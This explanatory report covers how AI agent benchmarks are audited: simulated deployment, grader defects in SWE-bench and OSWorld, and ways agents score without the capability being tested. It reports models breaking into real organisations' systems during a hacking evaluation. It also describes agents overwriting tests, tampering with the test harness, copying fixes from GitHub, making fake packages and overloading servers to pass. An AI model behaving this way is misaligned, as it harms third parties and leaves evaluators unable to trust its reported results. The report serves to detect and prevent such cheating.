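One way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from real conversations. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's last answer and has a new model write a replacement. OpenAI then searches the new answers for bad behaviour and estimates how often it will occur after release. Because the conversations are a sample of actual traffic, they contain roughly the right mix of requests, and the estimate needs no reweighting. OpenAI can also check its forecasts against real traffic once the model is released.

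In a study of GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at the kinds of bad behaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after release. The method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. The new model was also much worse at distinguishing these conversations from real use than at distinguishing ordinary tests from real use.

Agents are harder to evaluate this way. When a new model takes a different action, the old record doesn't contain what the files or websites would have returned, so someone has to simulate the response. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind the method, reports only promising early results for work that relies heavily on tools. The conversation also keeps traces of the older model. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages in real conversations,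 and the identity of the original model still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation in how test-like they seemed. Real conversations also have no hidden tests to check the agent's work, so this approach is better for studying how an agent behaves than whether it finished the job.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

The opposite error has also done real damage. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. By September the company knew of a fourth incident. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

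In its September assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had seen evidence that their surroundings were real, but they discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

Test makers usually worry that models may behave better when they suspect a test, but the incidents suggest that models may also behave worse, because nobody gets hurt in a simulation. A high rate of harmful actions in an obviously artificial test could therefore overstate the danger in normal use, and a model that mistakes real systems for a test could take actions there that it would otherwise refuse. Test makers should record exactly what the agent was told about its surroundings as one of the test conditions. They should also block the network themselves and check the block before each run, because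 telling an agent that it has no internet access doesn't cut the connection.

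## Auditing tasks and graders for errors

A grader should pass every solution that satisfies the instruction and fail every other solution. Many graders don't do this, including some that experts have screened. In the SWE-bench family, many grading errors come from using tests that developers wrote to check one particular fix.

The standard is hard to apply because people can disagree about what an instruction requires. A good engineer infers some requirements from the surrounding code, so a hidden test can fairly check a few things that the issue leaves out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, distinguishes real gaps in the instruction from ambiguity that an agent can resolve by studying nearby code. Reviewers don't always agree on which of the two a task has.

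### Five kinds of defect

Overly strict tests check for details that a correct solution doesn't need. In the task pylint-4551, a user asks for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to read type hints. The developer's fix adds a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, although the name appears nowhere in the issue. An agent can get the diagrams right and still fail, because the test file stops with an import error before it checks anything.

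Other tests enforce requirements that aren't in the instruction. The pull request behind sympy-18199 fixed three issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The agent sees only one of those issues, about a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

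Weak tests let wrong solutions through. In django-10973, the agent has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables can hold only text, so the developer's fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses a password that is already text, and *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that passed without the conversion. The paper counts them as wrong because they fail on a password stored as a number. Arguably, they still do what the issue asks, since it concerns the environment variable and not unusual passwords.

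A task's instructions can conflict with its reference solution or grader. One task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, tells the agent to use the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. Another asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the grader searches the list for ordinary drug names. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, reported 12 such defects to the benchmark's makers, who confirmed them all. The tasks had already been through several rounds of review involving nine subject experts.

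Finally, the environment can make a task impossible. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in the desktop benchmark OSWorld that asks for the battery percentage, but the folder that should hold battery information is empty on the released virtual machine. Environments can also break after release. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

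Weak tests cause false passes, while the other four defects mostly cause false fails. An auditor who looks only at failed runs will therefore miss most weak tests.

### How to run an audit

1. **Run the reference solution and an empty one.** The reference solution must pass and the empty one must fail. Each run should start from a clean environment, and the auditor should repeat the runs because some tests fail at random. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, which grew out of the work by Zhu and colleagues, goes further and calls for a program that can solve every task automatically. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the ones it could validate on its own infrastructure. This step finds broken environments, but it can't find overly strict tests: the reference solution to pylint-4551 passes, since it contains `get_annotation`. It also needs adapting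 where the right response is to change nothing, as in some τ-bench tasks.

2. **Screen every task with a model.** The model reads the instruction, reference solution, tests and environment files together and looks for contradictions. Tu and colleagues had five models screen 50 bioinformatics tasks for under $15. Experts had separately found 24 problems in those tasks. The best single model found 13 of them, and the five models together found 20. All five also caught something the experts had missed, a reference solution that drops two samples without any mention of this in the instruction. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know a solution well stop noticing the choices built into it.

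3. **Read the failed runs.** If strong agents keep failing with the same error, the task may be at fault. The records have to be complete enough to show what happened. When Dong and colleagues took away the screenshots, the number of false fails that two model reviewers detected fell from 14 to 8 and from 10 to 6.

4. **Have several experts review each suspect task independently.** They should judge the instruction, tests and reference solution before they see the model's report or one another's answers. For the 2024 screening of SWE-bench, OpenAI labelled 50 tasks by hand and used them to test each reviewer before the work began. One reviewer is too few. When two groups of people and two models judged the same 104 failed runs for Dong and colleagues, the share of verdicts they called wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The sample contained every run on which the models had disagreed, so it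 was harder than average.

5. **Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance.** Suppose three reviewers each spot a real defect 60% of the time and wrongly flag a sound task 10% of the time, independently of one another. If a single flag is enough to drop a task, they remove 94% of the defective tasks and 27% of the sound ones. If it takes two flags, they remove 65% and 3%. Benchmark makers with plenty of spare tasks can afford the first rule. It would badly overstate the number of defects in an existing set, so an auditor who wants that number should use a majority vote or have a second team recheck the flags.

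Model screening results are leads for people to check and shouldn't be read as a defect rate. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran an auditor based on Claude Opus 4.7 over 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major defects in 25.7% of the tasks. People who checked 56 of the major findings confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least partly. The auditor also missed some known problems. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had separately fixed 21 problems, and a version of the auditor that could also read records of agents' runs identified 14 of them exactly.

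Those records also help with precision. People fully confirmed 92% of 25 major findings that the auditor made on SWE-bench Verified with run records. When it audited eight benchmarks both with and without records, the audits without records flagged as major only about half of the major defects found with records.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The 2024 screening for SWE-bench Verified used the strictest rule for disagreements: one reviewer's serious objection was enough to drop a task. Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had issue text that was too vague, and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI accepted that it was probably discarding good tasks to gain confidence in the rest. At least two flawed tasks, pylint-4551 and sympy-18199, still passed the screening.

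OpenAI returned to the set in February 2026 to audit 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the tasks: 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests that checked requirements the issue didn't state, and 5.1% had other problems. The auditor built by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues also flagged pylint-4551 and sympy-18199, without access to OpenAI's findings.

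The 59.4% defect rate applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, so it represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The rate can't be extended to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 for giving o3 trouble, and defective tasks are likely to do that. Overly strict tests are probably rarer among the 362, since o3 passed them reliably, although it may have remembered some of the solutions. Weak tests could well be more common there, because they make a task easier to pass. OpenAI was looking for reasons that agents fail, so the audit provides little evidence about false passes.

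The 82 defective tasks matter for scores near the top. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best result at the time was 80.9%. But an agent can pass a defective task by guessing the hidden requirement or, as OpenAI's memory tests suggested, by recalling the solution. So 83.6% isn't a true ceiling, and an agent at 80% may still be failing a fair number of sound tasks.

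### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and by July 2026 it had audited that too. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and agents' attempts for every task and flagged 286, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways.

| | Agent-assisted review | Review by engineers |
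|---|---|---|
| Who examined the tasks | Coding agents, in several independent passes | Five trained software engineers per task |
| What they worked from | The repository, test runs and agents' failed attempts | The instruction, tests and reference solution first, then the filter's analysis |
| Who settled the result | A researcher | The engineers, with further investigation of disagreements |
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4% of 731) | 249 (34.1% of 731) |
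| Tasks marked mainly for weak tests | 4.1% of 731 | 9.4% of 731 |

The two reviews agreed fairly well on what was wrong. Where the agents named a type of defect, the engineers' labels overlapped with it in 74% of cases. The engineers were more likely to call a task broken and more often gave several reasons. OpenAI concludes that the agent-assisted review found the same broad problems but undercounted them.

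That is plausible, especially for weak tests, because an agent that investigates failed attempts has little reason to notice that the tests are too easy. It can also search the repository and decide that the code there resolves an apparent gap in the instruction. But the engineers may have been too severe, because they knew that every task they reviewed had been flagged, and later in the review they saw the filter's reasons. Without a more trustworthy third judgment, the difference between 200 and 249 is best treated as uncertainty in the result. OpenAI's own estimate is about 30%. The 445 tasks that the filter passed got no detailed review, so they could add to the total.

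Agents sometimes pass broken tasks. The best agent's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count, the minimum is 105. Some of these passes probably came from weak tests, and others from guesses that happened to match a strict test. A claim that 30% of tasks are broken therefore can't be used to correct a score without looking at the individual runs. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

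### Wrong solutions that pass

An auditor can find false passes by writing better tests and regrading the old solutions. Yu and colleagues did this for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5 to write the tests.

GPT-5 first wrote extra tests based on the issue, the reference solution and the original tests, and loosened any that depended on incidental details of the reference solution. A separate program traced which lines of code the fix affected, and GPT-5 added tests for lines that no test had run. Next, GPT-5 tried to write subtly wrong versions of the reference solution that still passed the original tests, and models voted on whether each version was wrong. If a version judged wrong also passed the new tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to catch it. If a version judged correct failed a new test, GPT-5 relaxed that test.

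Yu and colleagues then regraded 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these patches (19.78%), with at least one rejection in 251 of the 500 tasks. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points, and the top agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

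New tests can have the same defects as old ones. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that those for 53 tasks required details specific to the reference solution, much as the tests for pylint-4551 do. They corrected those tests before calculating the results above. Without the new tests for those 53 tasks, 1,683 patches, or 15.2%, would still be rejected. Both 15.2% and the original 19.78% would be too high if the inspection missed any overly strict tests, so "between 15% and 20%" is a fairer summary.

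Weak tests help some agents more than others. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) analysed the SWE-ABS verdicts for the top 30 agents on the leaderboard as of September 1, 2026. The strengthened tests had rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, with a range from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents.

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, chosen from those that at least one agent had passed. Scores on those tasks fell by an average of 16.46 points, slightly more than on Verified, although SWE-Bench Pro was much harder for agents at the time.

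KernelBench asks agents to write fast programs for graphics processors. Its grader ran each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues found that the grader therefore overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

### Correct solutions that fail

Benchmarks for computer use usually grade the result of a run, such as the agent's answer, the web page it reached or the contents of a file. Their makers must anticipate every acceptable result and often miss some. Dong and colleagues sampled 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two models reviewed every run. Two groups of people reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreement.

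| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Correct solution rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 |

Of the recorded failures, 15.3% were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Graders had rejected correct solutions in 10.7% of the runs, and the tasks were broken in 4.7%. There was too little evidence to decide another 3.3%. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader's text matching rejected the answer. In the broken AssistantBench tasks, agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work. The audit found no errors in WorkArena, but that could be luck because it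 covered so few runs per benchmark.

Dong and colleagues didn't review any passes, so their audit can't show whether these benchmarks score agents too low overall. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual check for both kinds of error in one of these benchmarks, OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. The reviewers found no false passes. Among the failures from an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, one reviewer found 37 false fails and the other found 35, with 34 in common. In one case, the agent had added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the grader checked only column C. In another, the agent had used typed commands rather than the graphical interface, which is acceptable unless the instruction rules it out.

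These results suggest that the grading method affects whether errors fail correct answers or pass wrong ones. A check against one expected result tends to reject valid alternatives its makers didn't foresee, whereas software tests pass any mistake they don't exercise. There are many exceptions. Strict tests in SWE-bench Verified fail correct solutions, and Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's lenient text matching and model-based grader overstated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points, although WebArena also rejects correct answers.

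Few benchmark makers warn users about these problems. All ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed fell short on reporting, and eight of them didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. Under the checklist, makers should estimate the effect of flaws they can't remove and explain how to interpret scores in light of them.

### How grader errors change a score

Suppose an agent correctly solves 70 of 100 tasks, and the grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 20% of wrong ones. Then 63 of the 70 correct solutions and 6 of the 30 wrong ones pass, so the observed score is 69%, close to the true 70%. Now suppose a better agent correctly solves 90 tasks. Then 81 correct solutions and 2 of the 10 wrong ones pass, for a score of 83%. The measured improvement between the two agents is 14 points, although the true improvement is 20.

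In terms of the true solve rate *p*, the false-fail rate *f* and the false-pass rate *g*, the observed rate is

$S = p(1-f) + (1-p)g$

The errors cancel when the grader produces as many false fails as false passes, or $pf = (1-p)g$. This happens at $p = g/(f+g)$, which is about 67% in the example. The score is too high for agents below that point and too low for agents above it. An agent near that point can therefore get a nearly correct score even when the grader makes many mistakes.

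Fixing only one kind of error can make a score less accurate. If the makers in the example removed every false fail but left the false passes, the first agent would score 76% instead of 69%, further from its true 70%. But the measured gap between the two agents would become more accurate, rising from 14 points to 16.

When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed the SWE-bench Verified tasks their auditor had flagged, average performance rose by 9.9%. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the benchmark's tests, scores fell by 14.56 points. Each method corrects mainly one kind of error, so neither adjusted score is a good estimate of the true success rate. Removing tasks that agents often fail would also raise the average even if some of those tasks were sound.

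The percentages from these audits can't be used directly in the formula, because *f* and *g* are shares of correct and wrong solutions. The 17.7% for the median agent on SWE-bench Verified is a share of passes, and the 10.7% for computer-use benchmarks is a share of failures. Auditors can convert them by counting. As an illustration, if both percentages applied to an agent that scores 80%, false passes would make up 14.2 points (17.7% of 80) and false fails 2.1 points (10.7% of 20). The true rate would be 80 − 14.2 + 2.1, or about 68%. The grader would have rejected about 3% of the correct solutions (2.1 out of 68) and accepted about 44% of the wrong ones (14.2 out of 32).

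A false-pass rate of 44% is plausible even for tests that developers wrote for real software, because a strong agent's wrong patches are probably mostly near misses, which weak tests are worst at catching. The same tests might reject nearly all of a weak agent's mistakes. So *g* can rise as agents improve, and an error rate measured on last year's agents may not apply to this year's.

Error rates also differ between agents of similar strength. In the verdicts that Dong, Zhan and Hu analysed, the share of passing patches that the stronger tests rejected varied between agents by more than chance would explain, with a spread of about 2 points. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so applying the same correction to every agent can't settle which of two neighbours is better. Checking a small sample of each agent's passes doesn't help much either.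 If an auditor checks 100 passes from an agent that scores 80%, its corrected score still has a standard error of about 3 points.

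## Finding ways to pass without the capability

On a multiple-choice test, a model can score without the capability being tested by guessing or by remembering answers from training. An agent can also search the web, read the files around it and change the software that will grade it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that every action that can raise the score is in practice part of the task, whatever the benchmark's makers intended.

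*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025), a write-up for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task's makers want it to measure and how they built it. CAISI's *Background* to the same work states that only the evaluator's intent matters. Under this definition, an agent can cheat without breaking a written rule.

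Most known shortcuts fall into five groups:

- Trivial responses: the grader accepts an empty answer, or a list of every possible answer.
- Retrievable solutions: the answer is on the public web. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, CAISI found that GPT-5 and o3 had sometimes taken the answer from walkthroughs that people posted afterwards.
- Leaked files: the makers leave the answer or the hidden tests where the agent can read them. CAISI discovered that a configuration file in its own Cybench setup contained a solution.
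- Predictable task generators: a program creates the task data in a pattern that gives the answer away. In one task, the agent had to work out which variables cause which, but the generator always listed causes before effects. Assuming that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639.
- Graders the agent can influence: in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, agents could overwrite the tests. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% this way without doing any of the jobs. Detailed feedback on repeated submissions is a subtler case, because it can reveal the hidden target bit by bit.

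### Control runs

The easiest way to look for shortcuts is to run an agent that clearly lacks the capability. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. It passes the tasks in which the customer's request breaks the airline's rules, because the grader checks that the booking database hasn't changed. It therefore gets the same credit as a good agent that looks up the ticket, reads the rules and refuses.

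The do-nothing agent beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. Zhu also gives 35% for o3-mini-high in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a talk about the same work. The problem is much smaller on τ-bench's retail tasks, because only 6% of them call for no change.

An agent can score 38% with no skill at all, but that doesn't justify subtracting 38 points from other scores. Suppose an agent passes 50% of the airline tasks. If it passes every task that calls for no change, only 12 of its 50 points come from the 62% of tasks that need an action, so it passes 19% of those. If it fails every no-change task, all 50 points come from tasks that need an action, and it passes 81% of them. Subtracting 38 points assumes the first case. The GPT-4o agent shows that this assumption can be wrong, since the subtraction would give it a negative score. Real agents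 sometimes change bookings they should leave alone, which is the mistake the no-change tasks are meant to catch.

It is better to report two pass rates, one for tasks that require no change and one for the rest, with the do-nothing agent's result beside each. The benchmark's makers can also repair the tasks by requiring evidence that the agent looked up the booking and explained the refusal, or by pairing each forbidden request with a similar permitted one and giving credit only when the agent handles both correctly.

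Different controls find different flaws. An agent that dumps the whole database into its reply passes another 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the grader only searches the reply for certain text. An empty response usually fails on coding benchmarks, because at least one hidden test fails on the unchanged code. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) confirmed that an empty patch fails all 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. But under the original harness, a scripted agent got full marks by tampering with the program that runs the tests, without changing the source code.

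A score from tampering should be interpreted differently from a do-nothing score. The 100% on SWE-Lancer shows how much an agent could gain by overwriting the tests, but not that any published score was obtained that way. A report should therefore keep the two controls separate, run both in the same harness as the real agents, and break the results down by task type. Few benchmark makers report even the simplest control. Zhu and colleagues found no results for a trivial agent in the reports on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, τ-bench, WebArena, MLE-bench, Cybench or BIRD.

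### How often agents use shortcuts

Control runs show that a shortcut exists, but someone has to read the records of agents' runs to find out whether they take it. In July 2026, Shao and colleagues read the records of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks, looking for cases where the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the resulting score overstated the capability.

A shortcut in a task doesn't invalidate the score if the agent doesn't use it. One task in AutoLab, a set of research and engineering problems, asks for a fast program that joins two tables. The environment contained the expected row count and checksum, which the agent could have returned directly, but it wrote a real program instead, so the score was sound. A score can also be wrong when the agent hasn't tried to exploit anything. In a task from WildClawBench, an agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing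 the summary, and the harness gave the empty submission a perfect score.

Where a comparison exists, Shao and colleagues measure the damage as

$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$

*G* is the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. For the task about causes and effects, *G* is 0.639 − 0.018, or 0.621.

The audit first uses a filter to pick out suspicious passages from a run, such as a read of a private file. GPT-5.5 then receives one passage at a time, with the task's rules and the score. It can open saved files but can't rerun anything, and it must cite evidence for each link. Finally, the audit checks that the cited evidence exists and that the affected work received credit.

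| Benchmark | Runs audited | Flagged | What the runs were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% | Passing runs only |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% | One per task; flags include unused shortcuts |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 21.7% | Chosen because they looked suspicious |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 130 | 10.8% | Chosen because they looked suspicious |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 9.5% | Not preselected |
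| MLS-Bench Lite and four internal benchmarks | 820 | 0% | Not preselected |

The first two percentages measure different things. In Frontier Science, OpenAI's set of scientific research problems, agents often found the paper a problem came from and copied its solution. The 331 flagged runs are 67% of those that passed, but 34% of the 960 attempted. AutoLab's 66.7% is the share of tasks that had a shortcut (24 of 36), and in several of those, including the table-joining task, the agent did the work honestly. The SWE-bench rates can't be generalized to the whole benchmarks, because Shao and colleagues started from suspicious runs.

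Using a model as the judge adds some error. People labelled 53 Frontier Science runs by hand, and the judge flagged 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied, along with 2 of the 12 genuine solutions. It probably undercounts copying on this benchmark, since it flagged 31 runs in total and people found 38. Where copying is rare, false alarms at a rate of 2 in 12 would outnumber the real cases. But the judge flagged none of the 820 runs in the last row of the table, so its false alarm rate must be much lower there. Four of the five benchmarks in that row are internal suites, though, and the team includes Tencent staff, so outsiders can't check why the judge found no copying in them.

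GPT-5.5 also judged the 283 Frontier Science runs it had produced itself. It flagged 65.0% of them, compared with 69.7% for Kimi K2.6. The difference could be due to chance, so the comparison doesn't clearly show that GPT-5.5 was lenient toward its own work, but it can't rule that out.

The values of *G* are the weakest part of the audit. There are only five, ranging from 0.447 to 1.00. Two come from another benchmark, EdgeBench, one from a task that Shao and colleagues constructed as a probe, and one from the empty summary. The fifth, for Frontier Science, is the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) minus the average score of the other runs (0.403). The two groups may differ in more than access to the paper. For example, a persistent agent may be better at both finding papers and solving problems.

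Five cases show that a shortcut can account for most of a score, but they don't show how much shortcuts raise a benchmark's average, which also depends on how often agents use them. If 5% of runs use a shortcut and gain 60 percentage points on average, the benchmark's score rises by only 3 percentage points.

### Blocking retrieval on SWE-Bench Pro

Rerunning the same tasks with the shortcut blocked gives much better evidence. Dan and colleagues report that an unnamed frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those 351. Losing the other 114 lowers its score on the 731-task set by about 16 percentage points.

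Some of the 114 would probably have failed in any rerun, because agents don't solve the same tasks every time and a group chosen because the agent passed can only get worse. Comparing results on all tasks and counting changes in both directions avoids this problem. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the benchmark, did this for one model. According to Dan and colleagues, 186 passes became failures when the repair blocked the leaks, and 15 failures became passes. Luck alone should make the two numbers about equal, and the imbalance is far too large for that. The small number of failures that became passes also suggests that ordinary variation between runs was small.

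The other 237 results show that a model that copied a solution could often have passed without copying. Counting all 351 copied solutions as failures would lower the score by 48 points, three times the drop that appeared when the shortcut was closed. Some of the 237 may still not reflect skill, because blocking GitHub does not stop a model from using solutions it memorised in training.

The effect varies greatly between models. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, it contacted sites that host code in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 runs. A leaderboard with open network access therefore partly ranks agents by how readily they look up the answer, and a single correction would overcorrect the scores of agents that seldom do.

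Older checks can't establish whether newer models cheat. In CAISI's 2025 review of SWE-bench Verified, o3 used a later version of the code to solve 2 of 498 tasks, and none of the other four models did so. Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. It occurred in 0.1% to 0.3% of runs on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, but in 4.8% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities. Hamin and Edelman present these rates as lower bounds.

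Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published higher figures for its hacking tests in July 2026. It counts as cheating any forbidden or out-of-scope action taken to reach the goal, whether or not the model meant to deceive. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates include failed attempts, so they aren't comparable with CAISI's and are weak evidence of how much cheating inflates scores.

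It is also unclear whether stronger models cheat more. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributed much of the difference between models to how developers train them. But CAISI notes that more capable models generally cheated more when researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave them impossible versions of common benchmarks. Evaluators should probably repeat the check for every new model.

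### When searching is part of the job

Programmers look things up all the time, and an agent that never did would be less useful. But the bugs in SWE-bench have already been fixed, and CAISI treats reading the later code as cheating because nobody can look up the fix for a new bug in real work. A useful test is whether the information would exist when the agent is given such a task in real use. Documentation and software packages would exist, but the fix for the bug wouldn't.

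This test works less well when the answer is public. One AutoLab task asks for the smallest network of comparisons that can sort 16 numbers. The task description identifies a known best solution with 60 comparisons, and the agent submitted it. Shao and colleagues count the score as misleading because the task was supposed to measure an agent's ability to search for such a network, but an engineer who needed one would also use the known solution.

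How to interpret the 67% for Frontier Science depends on the same choice. The copied solutions don't support the claim that agents can work out research problems for themselves. They could support the narrower claim that agents can answer research questions with the help of the literature, since finding the right paper is part of that skill. Even then, the questions must resemble those that users will ask, and most users don't already have a paper that contains the answer.

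Benchmarks of web research test a model's ability to search, but a model can skip the research by finding a copy of the benchmark's answers online. Scale AI, an evaluation company, found models looking up the answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. Blocking the site lowered performance by about 15%.

Evaluators need to write down which methods are allowed, and their first version may be wrong. CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench used to forbid agents from looking up more information about a vulnerability, although its staff thought it reasonable to download the affected program's source code, as human researchers do. The new rule allows the source code but forbids published analyses and exploits. Another new rule requires agents to exploit the vulnerability named in the task, because several models had passed by overloading the server until it stopped responding. CAISI's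 *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating only rules that the evaluators intend to enforce, because models that obey an unenforced rule will score lower than equally able models that break it.

### Closing shortcuts without losing realism

Isolating the agent removes the shortcut before the run. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the agent's machine can connect only to the model. The answer may already be on the machine, though, so blocking the network isn't enough. Agents working on SWE-bench Verified had found information about later fixes in the project's change history. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent could access both the finished solution and the hidden tests, and its patch was identical to the real one. Dan and colleagues therefore also removed the later history.

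Closing one shortcut can lead agents to another. When Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling couldn't download a software package, they sometimes made a fake version of it. Their solutions then passed the tests on the machine where the agents had worked. Dan and colleagues caught them by copying only the patch to a fresh machine and running the tests there, where the fake package was missing. A fake inside the patch would survive this step, so they also inspect the patches. Grading on a fresh machine can also fail a correct fix if it needs a package that the agent installed and the grader doesn't have.

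Reading transcripts of what an agent did can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to block. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which several models review each transcript, using a list of known tricks, examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, and the intended solution. People then check the cases of successful cheating. Including the intended solution made the models' reviews noticeably more reliable, especially on puzzles, where an odd-looking step may be correct.

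Some shortcuts look like good engineering even to a careful reader. One timing test used the same inputs for its warm-up and its timed run. An agent stored its results during the warm-up and returned them in about 0.009 milliseconds in the timed run. Programmers often store results this way, so only a reviewer who knows how the test measures time can spot the shortcut. Transcript reviewers should see the grader's design along with the agent's actions. When they find a shortcut that affects many runs, the evaluator should close it and rerun the tasks, since the SWE-Bench Pro results show how misleading it can be to mark every affected run as a failure.

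These restrictions make the test less like real work. In CAISI's runs, agents used the internet most often to install packages, and on hacking tasks they also consulted documentation and a public database of factored numbers. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, while its hacking tests allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites. An offline score is better evidence that an agent can find a fix by itself, but it may understate how well the agent will perform for a company that gives it web access.

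Evaluators with enough resources should run the benchmark both with and without internet access, and read the transcripts from the runs with access. The difference between the two scores reflects both legitimate help and copying, so it doesn't measure cheating alone. At a minimum, evaluators should publish what the agent could access alongside its score. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading the transcripts those evaluators had posted.

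## Testing whether a model has seen the tasks

Taking an agent offline doesn't remove what the model learned in training, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge for SWE-Bench Pro V2. Outsiders have a hard time checking whether a model saw the tasks in training because most developers keep their training data private. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs, such as a model reproducing a task's original fix without being shown it.

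### How tasks reach training data

A model can see a task most directly through the project's own repository, since many developers train models on code from GitHub. A copy of the repository made after the fix contains the corrected code, and the pull request, its discussion and the release notes describe the change. Most tasks are old enough to have entered training data this way. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, cite a finding that 94% of SWE-bench issues predate the training cutoffs of the most common models.

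Copies of the benchmark put the issue, the fix and the tests together. Published records of agents' runs also contain working patches and the steps that led to them. A model that has memorized a task may paraphrase it in synthetic data used to train another model, and the paraphrase can keep the idea of the fix without any wording that a search would find.

A model could have seen a benchmark's tasks if they are publicly available, but their availability doesn't show that it did. *AgentSeal* audits whether SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, solutions and tests appear in public code sources, and does not claim that any model trained on them.

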